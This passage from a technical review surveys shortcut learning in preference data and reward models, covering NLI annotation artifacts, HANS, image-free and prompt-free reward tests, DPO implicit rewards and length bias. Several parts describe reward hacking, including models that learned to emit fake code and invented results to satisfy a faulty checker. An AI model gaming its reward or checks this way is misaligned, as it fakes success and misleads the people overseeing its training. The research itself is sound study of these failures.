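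log-odds of the rater's choice = default + attention × true difference in quality.

The default includes influences such as a preference for a familiar format. Suppose the better answer's score is 2.20 higher. A fully attentive rater with no default picks it 90% of the time. With attention of 0.1, this falls to 55%, and adding a default of 0.5 in favour of the other answer lowers it to 43%. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In the Bradley-Terry model, both appear as small differences in score.

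More labels can compensate for low attention, but a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. More labels cannot remove a consistent default among raters, which the reward model learns as if it were quality. Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking when most raters choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but raters notice C's flaws mainly when comparing it with B. If the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.1 for A over C, the best-fitting scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, which puts B above A.

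The same question about the pattern of errors applies to automatic checkers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If the difference is positive, errors mostly slow training, but if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. Under that definition, the true-positive and false-positive rates are a and b in the theorem of Wen and colleagues, and the condition for improvement is again that a exceeds b.

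As this theory predicts, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of coding tasks with weak tests, found that wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common in any of three model families. This held even though close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

But an average error rate can hide errors that models can learn to exploit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately faulty checkers. Random errors only delayed learning. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly but stopped improving too early. The initial error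 rate did not predict which of these would happen. This supports the outcome view's concern about systematic errors, though a checker that never accepted wrong answers would have prevented both failures.

### Where the two views part

The views make different predictions on five points.

One test is to remove the photograph or passage and train a reward model on what remains. If the model picks the preferred answer in each pair almost as well as it would with the evidence, the pairs did not require the evidence, as the data view predicts. If accuracy drops to chance and policies trained on the same pairs still learn shortcuts, the outcome view gains support. High accuracy without the evidence shows only that a shortcut was available. To find out whether a reward model with full access uses it, investigators also need to test that model on pairs where the shortcut and the evidence favour different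 answers.

The views also differ on whether raters err systematically on conflicting pairs. Random errors would weaken the signal without reversing it. In a fair test, raters would have the evidence and enough time to use it. If they then mostly choose the grounded answer, collecting more such pairs should work. If they choose the shortcut more than half the time, that favours the outcome view, because more pairs would reinforce the shortcut.

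A third disagreement is about whether trained models stop using the evidence. Measuring how much a model's responses change when a photograph is altered, before and after preference training, would show this. If the responses changed less only after training on pairs that the model could win without the photograph, that would favour the data view. The outcome view would be favoured if the same decline followed training on accurately judged pairs that required the photograph. If there were no decline, any shortcuts would probably date from before the preference training.

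Checking answers against a sound key is a cleaner test because it removes the rater's errors, while the training signal still depends only on the output. On problems where guessing and recall rarely succeed, the data view predicts that reasoning will become more valid as accuracy rises. If invalid reasoning persisted or spread on these problems, that would strongly support the outcome view.

Finally, the two remedies, judging the steps and changing the data, can be compared on the same budget. If step-by-step feedback reduces shortcuts where added conflicting pairs do not, outcome-only signals are probably the main problem. If new data are enough while the signal stays the same, the data view is right about the cause. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives that view some support by proving that, with good data coverage, learning from outcome judgements is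 not fundamentally harder than learning from step judgements. An improvement from a remedy that changes both the signal and the judge's information would not favour either view. *ContextRL* (2026), for example, gives the reward model a full worked solution instead of only the final answer, so the judge has more evidence and can also assess the steps.

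## Labels that can be guessed: annotation artifacts and hypothesis-only baselines

Research on natural language inference (NLI) made the test of removing the evidence and training a model on what remains well known in 2018. In NLI, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis is true if the premise is true, "contradiction" means it is false if the premise is true, and "neutral" means the premise doesn't settle whether it is true. The premise is the evidence, like the photograph in the fruit bowl example, so a model that chooses a label without using it is not giving a grounded answer.

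A partial-input test withholds part of the input. In NLI, the usual version is the hypothesis-only baseline, a model trained to predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They used photo captions as premises and recruited about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker read a caption, without seeing the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave as examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".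 Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used much the same procedure for MultiNLI, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 pairs and takes its premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls.

Under this procedure, workers were given the label first and developed quick ways of writing a sentence to fit it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. For entailed sentences, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral sentences, they added a detail that the caption left open, such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason beginning with "because". For contradictions, they used words such as "nobody" and "no",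 or wrote that someone was "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their examples include "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick").

Hypothesis length was another clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

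### A classifier without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, on the hypotheses and their labels. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. Even "sleeping" and "nobody" appear in only a small percentage of contradictions, so the classifier had to combine many clues to reach these scores.

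They then called the test items that fastText got right "easy" and the rest "hard". They tested three of the best NLI models of the time, giving each model both sentences. The MultiNLI figures are for genres that also appear in the training data.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
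| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that these models relied heavily on the artifacts. The drop supports this, but it is an imprecise measure of how heavily they relied on them. A model that used only the same clues as fastText would get every hard item wrong, so DIIN's score of 72.7% suggests that it often used the premise. Some hard items may also be difficult for other reasons. If a worker meant to write a contradiction but most later annotators judged the pair neutral, the wording will still suggest contradiction, and the item will tend to fall into the hard group.

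The next generation of models, which were trained on large amounts of ordinary text before learning the task, still showed a gap. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used a stricter division, based on phrases that usually went with one label. In the SNLI training data, for example, 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. RoBERTa, a strong model of 2019, scored 98.9% when the phrases suggested the right label and 75.8% when they suggested a wrong one. InferSent, an older model, scored 97.2% and 58.9%.

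Liu and colleagues also removed the training examples that contained such phrases. After training on the remaining 44%, ESIM scored 68.8% on the hard items, against 64.2% after training on a random sample of the same size. Its accuracy on the easy items fell from 97.2% to 88.2%. The remaining labels and the training objective had not changed, so the choice of examples alone changed how much the model relied on the phrases.

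### Ten datasets made in three ways

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets, grouped by how they were made. In elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis for a given label. In judged datasets, people labelled sentence pairs that a program had assembled. In recast datasets, a program converted data from another language task into NLI pairs. On six of the ten datasets, the hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

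| Dataset | How it was made | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Elicited | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Judged | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Judged | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Judged | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Judged | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Recast | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Recast | 61.1% | 57.5% |
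| DPR | Recast | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The two elicited datasets show the largest gains over the baseline, as one would expect if the workers' habits were the cause. However, Poliak and colleagues found no general trend by construction method, and the recast datasets also had problems. FN+ contains many false hypotheses made by replacing one word of a true sentence, which sometimes produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". The model could therefore learn that ungrammatical sentences were usually not entailed.

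SPR is less clearly flawed. Its hypotheses describe properties such as whether a participant in an event was sentient. The model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which general knowledge is enough to do. The score shows that many SPR items don't test the use of a premise, but that knowledge would be reliable elsewhere, unlike the link between "cat" and contradiction.

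*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) examined whether clues learned from one dataset help a model guess labels in another. Performance was measured by AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A hypothesis-only model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.65 on SNLI, whose writers had received similar instructions, but 0.46 on JOCI, where the clues it had learned were slightly misleading.

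To counter this, Zhang and colleagues weighted each training example by about 1/P(label | hypothesis). If a hypothesis-only model assigned an example's label a probability of 90%, the example received a weight of about 1.1. At a probability of 10%, the weight was near 10. At the setting that best removed the clues from MultiNLI, the weighting raised the DIIN model's accuracy on the JOCI dataset from 41.2% to 48.6%. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 76.2% to 66.7%, since the clues had helped it predict labels there.

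### Testing the trained model: HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested what models with access to the premise had learned. They suspected that the models assumed entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis. They also tested two narrower rules, which assume that a premise entails any unbroken sequence of its words, or any complete phrase or clause within it.

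The training data favoured these rules. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap rule and 261 (about 11% of the relevant examples) contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked. A model could handle those by learning a separate rule about negation while keeping the word-overlap rule for everything else.

McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 test examples, called HANS. The rules give the wrong answer on half of them. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. The models were almost always right where the rules worked, but mostly scored below 10% where the rules failed, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT was wrong on every example that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Online workers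 scored about the same on both kinds of example (75% and 77%), so their mistakes did not follow the rules.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples from the HANS templates to the training data, the models generally did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The models did not always improve on sentence types missing from the added examples. In one test, the added examples included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did, and BERT then got every entailed passive example wrong. It had probably replaced the old rule with the rule that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

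The low scores on HANS also overstate how completely the models followed the word-overlap rule. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) reports that BERT scored 12.9% on HANS examples without entailment, but 82.5% on MultiNLI examples without entailment in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so part of the failure may come from unfamiliar grammar. BERT still scored higher (96.4%) on high-overlap MultiNLI examples with entailment, which is consistent with a weaker preference for the rule on ordinary sentences.

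### What high and low scores prove

A high partial-input score proves that a shortcut exists, but a model that receives the full input may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they replaced a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field with one about a girl riding an ox across the Sahara.

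A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer after the edit and get most of the edited items wrong. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data, artifacts included, got about 73% of them right, so it had clearly learned to use the premise. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment. It scored 91% on the ordinary test set, so the artifacts may still have caused some of its errors on the edited items.

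A low score proves even less, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed with an artificial dataset. They added one of three code words to each premise and one of three others to each hypothesis, and made the combination determine the label:

| | Hypothesis word B | Hypothesis word D | Hypothesis word F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise word A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
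| **Premise word C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise word E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each word occurs once with each label, so neither half of the code predicts the label on its own. A model with both halves can get every item right without understanding either sentence. The word-overlap rule in HANS has the same property, because measuring overlap requires both sentences.

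Feng and colleagues found a natural example in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had missed. With "camera" as the extra word, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. In the training data, children mentioned near the word "camera" were usually smiling.

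A low score can also mean that the partial-input model was too weak. The DPR items in the table from Poliak and colleagues test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The premise might be "People raise dogs because they are obedient" and the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The hypothesis contains almost everything a person needs to judge it, yet the hypothesis-only model did no better than chance, and neither did the best published model that was given both sentences.

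### Whether every correlated word is an artifact

These studies looked for clues that seemed suspicious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language understanding task is spurious, because context can reverse the contribution of any word. "Amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They call a task a "competency problem" if no single feature makes any label more likely than another.

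They also explain why large datasets will almost never meet this standard. Suppose someone writing film reviews starts from a balanced set of ideas but discards a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones survive, so

P(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.2 this is 55.6% instead of 50%. In 100 reviews with the word, the excess is 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance, but in 10,000 it is 11. More data from the same writers therefore makes the bias easier to detect and easier for a model to learn, without making it smaller.

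When Gardner and colleagues applied this statistical test to SNLI, they found many more artifacts than earlier studies had, including common words such as "for" and "to", which were slightly more frequent in neutral pairs. They then gave a trained model one word at a time. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it and the 50 least associated. The model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was from the strongly associated group. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reveal how the model treats the words in a sentence.

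Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that correlation is not enough to identify a spurious feature. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will be correlated with positive reviews. Changing "The pizza was amazing" to "The movie was amazing" does not change the sentiment, but changing it to "The pizza was greasy" reverses the sentiment. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in a causal sense, and telling the two apart requires knowledge of the task. Eisenstein also shows that removing every correlation would require implausible coincidences, such as writers using negated and plain sentences equally often.

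"Not" is a harder case in NLI. Joshi and colleagues distinguish a word's necessity (how often replacing it would change the label) from its sufficiency (how often adding it would produce the label). A hypothesis such as "The differential will not grow" may contradict its premise only because of "not", so a good model has to use the word, but in combination with the premise. When Joshi and colleagues removed features of this kind from a model's internal representation, the model's performance fell considerably.

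Balancing single words also leaves other shortcuts in place. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of a training set with two positive phrases, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can memorize the four phrases and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would leave the model nothing to learn. The paper adds that people need default assumptions when context is incomplete, as when they look at a blurred photograph of bananas.

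The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is sensible if the only goal is to sort reviews, and their criterion is meant for testing whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein's criterion is more useful for deciding whether an answer is grounded, because it is based on what happens when the evidence changes. By that criterion, a model is taking a shortcut if it sees "not" and answers "contradiction" regardless of the premise.

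### From NLI labels to preference labels

The labels in these datasets were mostly right. Other workers relabelled a sample of each, and the majority label matched the writer's in 91.2% of the SNLI pairs and 92.6% of the MultiNLI pairs. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts don't make any particular example incorrect. The problem is which examples the datasets contain. A model can therefore learn a shortcut from accurate labels if the examples make one available, as the data view holds. The retraining on HANS-like examples shows that new examples can weaken a shortcut while the type of label stays the same.

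Preference data can have the same fault. If developers take most of the preferred responses from one model and most of the rejected ones from another, a reward model can reduce its loss by learning to tell the two styles apart. Researchers can look for such clues by withholding the prompt or the image, but a high score is harder to interpret than in NLI, because a clear, well-organized response may be the better one whatever the prompt was, while a hypothesis alone should rarely determine its label.

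A preference label may also reward the shortcut itself, since a rater may choose an answer because it sounds confident. The people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses, by contrast, didn't think that sentences about cats were more contradictory. The remedy that worked for HANS used templates that guaranteed the right label for every added example. Developers lose that guarantee if they rely on raters who follow the shortcut.

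An NLI classifier only labels sentences that someone else has written, so a false association between "nobody" and contradiction causes errors on the sentences where that association doesn't hold. A policy trained with a reward model writes its own outputs, so it can produce more of whatever the reward model overrates.

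## Whether reward models can pick the winner without the evidence

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, ran a test very similar to the hypothesis-only baseline, but on preference data. They trained some reward models to pick the better of two answers to a question about an image, and others on the same pairs without the images.

They used three public datasets. For VLFeedback, the vision-language model GPT-4V judged four answers to each question. For POVID, the rejected answers were good answers with false details inserted. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers, and the corrected versions became the preferred ones. The table gives accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset.

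| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Reward models that never received an image lost only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on average. Models trained with images lost 2.8 points when Li and colleagues removed the images for the test, so most of their accuracy on familiar data came from the text.

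### What a high score without the evidence can mean

One answer can be better than another regardless of what the image shows, for example because the other contradicts itself or ignores the question. A reward model that learns to penalise these faults has not learned a shortcut, because the rule still works when the image changes.

Suppose the text alone is enough to pick the better response in 70% of pairs, and the other 30% can be decided only with the image. A perfect judge without the images would get all of the first group right and half of the second by guessing, for a total of 85%. That is about the score on VLFeedback, so the score alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

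The small benefit from adding the images, 1.7 points on VLFeedback, is more informative. If the text-only model was at chance on the pairs that needed the image, and the full model got them all right, such pairs made up only 3.4% of the data. Alternatively, the full model may have been poor at using images, or the wording may have revealed the preferred answer even where the choice should have depended on the image.

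The wording of the answers is the most likely explanation for the POVID result. The rejected answers are worse because they contain details that don't match the photograph, and checking such details should usually require seeing it. A model that is right 99.5% of the time without the photograph must be using some other clue.

### Transfer and conflicting pairs

Li and colleagues tested each standard reward model, with images, on the other two datasets, where real differences in quality should still count but accidents of how its training dataset was made should not.

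| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on the familiar datasets and 68.1% on the unfamiliar ones. The model trained on POVID scored slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from about 79,000 questions to 3,000, average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

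Transfer between datasets can't settle whether a reward model relies on a shortcut. It can be poor because the people or models that labelled the two datasets value different things, or good because the datasets share the same accidental clue. The preferred answer is usually the longer one in VLFeedback and RLHF-V (59.8% and 67.8% of pairs), but in only 31.5% of pairs in POVID. A preference for long answers learned from VLFeedback would help on RLHF-V and hurt on POVID. The VLFeedback model did much better on POVID, so length was probably not its main clue.

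Li and colleagues tested this more directly by dividing each unfamiliar test set according to whether the text-only model had picked the right answer. The standard model's accuracy was lower on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong, by 39.5 points on average and by 14.2 to 57.5 points in individual tests. This gap should have been much smaller if the standard model had relied mainly on the images.

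The figure probably overstates the effect of the shortcut because some of these pairs, like some "hard" items in NLI, are difficult or wrongly labelled.

### How POVID created a shortcut

POVID often inserted false details by adding descriptions that the question hadn't asked for. For a question about the colour of the bananas, the good answer might be "The bananas are yellow" and the rejected one "The bananas are yellow, and a silver knife lies beside the bowl". A reward model can learn to give the unrequested description a lower score without checking whether there is a knife. In one example, Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers, and the reward models then failed to score the better answer higher, with or without the image.

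The text-only models may have been choosing by length, since added details make an answer longer. Li and colleagues removed test pairs until the preferred answer was the longer one as often as the shorter one, and the models became only slightly less accurate. Choosing by length alone would have scored at most about 68% on the original POVID pairs, far below 99.5%, so the models must have had other clues, which balancing can't remove until someone thinks to measure them.

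### Giving more weight to the pairs that need the image

Li and colleagues' remedy does not require anyone to identify the clue. They train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and multiply the main model's loss on each pair by

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss).

Suppose the main model gives the preferred answer a probability of 70%, for a loss of 0.36. If the text-only model gives it 95%, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.13. If the text-only model gives it 20%, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.82. The pair counts more than six times as much in the second case as in the first.

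This raised average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, but lowered it on the familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. Two smaller versions of the model gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. The labels hadn't changed and were still based only on the final answers, so the result supports the data view.

The better reward models also selected better answers. Li and colleagues had a vision-language model write 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images, the model scored 73.3 without selection. Selecting with the standard reward model trained on POVID lowered the score to 69.6, while selecting with the reweighted version raised it to 73.8. When the reward models were trained on RLHF-V instead, the score was 73.1 with the standard version and 79.6 with the reweighted one.

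Reweighting depends on correct labels for the conflicting pairs. If a rater wrongly chose the answer that sounded better, the text-only model will predict that label, and the pair will count for less. But a careless label that contradicts both the text and the image raises both losses. If the two losses are equal, the pair's weight is 0.5, about four times that of the easy pair above.

### Rewards that ignore the prompt

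Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested a reward model on preference data without images by replacing the prompts instead of removing them. They gave QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong open reward model, pairs of responses from its training data with prompts that belonged to other pairs. On average, the difference in reward between the two responses stayed close to its original value. Most of the difference should have disappeared unless one response was better written, because two answers about bananas, for example, are equally useless for a question about tax law.

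Mao and colleagues divide the reward for response y to prompt x into two parts:

r(x, y) = prompt-related reward(x, y) + prompt-free reward(y).

Many divisions would satisfy this equation. They choose the one in which the prompt-related part favours neither response on average over the prompts that could have led to the pair. If d is the prompt-free difference between responses A and B, then

average over prompts of σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − d) = 1/2.

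Suppose three equally likely prompts give reward differences of 3, 2 and 1. The prompt-free difference is then 2, because subtracting 2 leaves 1, 0 and −1. The logistic function turns these into 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, which average one half. The reward model prefers A under all three prompts, but only the first prompt adds anything in A's favour.

Mao and colleagues delay training on pairs in which the preferred response already has a large advantage that doesn't depend on the prompt. They first tried this on a dataset in which the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. A small reward model scored 50.6% on RewardBench after ordinary training and 55.8% with their method.

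In a second experiment, they added copies of existing pairs with the labels reversed and an instruction that justified the reversal. For example, if people had preferred the longer response, the new prompt asked for one "as short as possible". The same two responses then appeared with opposite labels, and the correct label depended on the prompt. Ordinary training on this mixture gave a RewardBench score of 46.4%, down from 52.0% with the original pairs alone. The reward model had developed a preference, independent of the prompt, for the responses that people had originally rejected. With the new method, the score was 51.6%.

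This result complicates the data view. The added pairs could not be ranked correctly without the prompt, but ordinary training still produced a reward that depended mostly on the response. The model had only about a billion parameters and the instructions were artificial, so larger models may do better.

On ordinary preference data, the method raised the score of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B from 72% to 82%. Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free difference as prejudice, but some of it may be legitimate, because a response with sound arithmetic deserves an advantage over one with an error under almost any prompt. They acknowledge that a reward may not split neatly into a sum of two parts, so they use the split only to choose training pairs, not to score responses.

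*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes tests that help separate these cases. In most of the benchmark, each item has one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. In the Focus section, the bad responses are off-topic because a language model answered a slightly altered prompt. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a larger reward model from the same series as the one Mao and colleagues examined, scored 95.4% on this section. It probably used the prompt, but the bad responses might also differ in style. A test without the prompts would show whether they do.

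The same model scored 37.2% when the prompt contained a precise constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". The best reward model in the comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3%. Reward models can be good at recognizing a prompt's topic and still miss a detail that decides which response is correct.

Malik and colleagues also included questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If it scores "red" far above "green", the difference must be an artifact, because both answers are equally good.

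### Judging a response by its first half

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the first part of both responses in each pair and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
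| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |

Using half of each response gave the same or nearly the same accuracy as using the full responses, and higher accuracy for RLHFlow. Accuracy in some categories changed much more than the total. With 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on ordinary chat and rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning.

DPO gave a similar result. After correcting for length, a policy trained on full responses won 24.9% of comparisons with a baseline model. A policy trained on the first half of each response won 25.2%, and one trained on the first quarter won 21.1%, about the same as the 21.5% before any preference training.

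An early clue can be legitimate. Qi and colleagues give the example of two answers to the question of which is larger, 9.11 or 9.9. Each states its conclusion in the first sentence and then compares the digits. The first sentence is enough to tell which answer is right, so a reward model that favours the correct one is not using an artifact. But it can do this without learning whether the explanation is valid.

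### Why DPO's implicit reward depends more on wording

In DPO, the policy's own probabilities define a response's implicit reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the explicit reward that a separate reward model computes from its internal state. The comparison used the same language models, preference pairs and loss for both.

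They first analysed a single training step, assuming that the network's internal representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the step raises the reward of a new response if its representation is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so the step usually raises the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response too.

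The effect of training on an implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens. Probabilities for the next token must sum to one, so making "Yes" more likely at the start of a response leaves less probability for "Certainly". Training on a preferred response that begins with "Yes" can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase that begins with "Certainly".

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases the wrong way round.

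The differences were smaller on ordinary preference data, and the implicit reward was sometimes better. The table gives averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
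| Mathematics | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, although it could not produce a single correct route.

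The labels and pairs were the same in each comparison, so neither the outcome view nor the data view alone explains these differences. The data may be consistent with several rules, as in the earlier example with two features, and the way the model computes its reward then affects which rule it learns. Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit reward did better when the test moved from chat to mathematics and code.

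### Length and other biases that developers try to remove

Length was one of the first shortcuts researchers studied in preference training. Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that much of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. A longer answer may also contain more useful information, so a correlation between length and reward is not always a fault.

Ye and colleagues try to correct for length and several other features, such as tone and agreement with the user, without changing the data. Their method, PRISM, penalizes any correlation between the reward and these features within a batch of training examples. It also requires a larger margin on pairs whose two responses have similar features, where the reward model has to rely on some other difference.

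On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses, the resulting reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or agreement. Its overall accuracy was 71.0%, the highest in the comparison. But it scored 46.9% on the Hard part, where the incorrect response has the more attractive style. This was slightly below chance, and the best rival scored 53.0%. Removing the average correlation did not solve these conflicting pairs.

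*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an answer's length affects reward models' preferences when its correctness is held fixed. For school mathematics problems, the study compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length would prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. An older model, based on the DeBERTa network, preferred it more often when it was padded. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for long answers.

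Fein and colleagues found that they could reduce some biases in a finished reward model. They average the model's internal states for padded answers and for concise ones, and take the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. With p as that direction, scaled to length 1, and h as the internal state for a response, they replace h with

h − (p · h)p

before the model calculates the reward. This removes the part of the state that lies along p.

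On RewardBench 2, the correction lowered the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, they picked a correct one 62.8% of the time with the correction and 62.1% without it.

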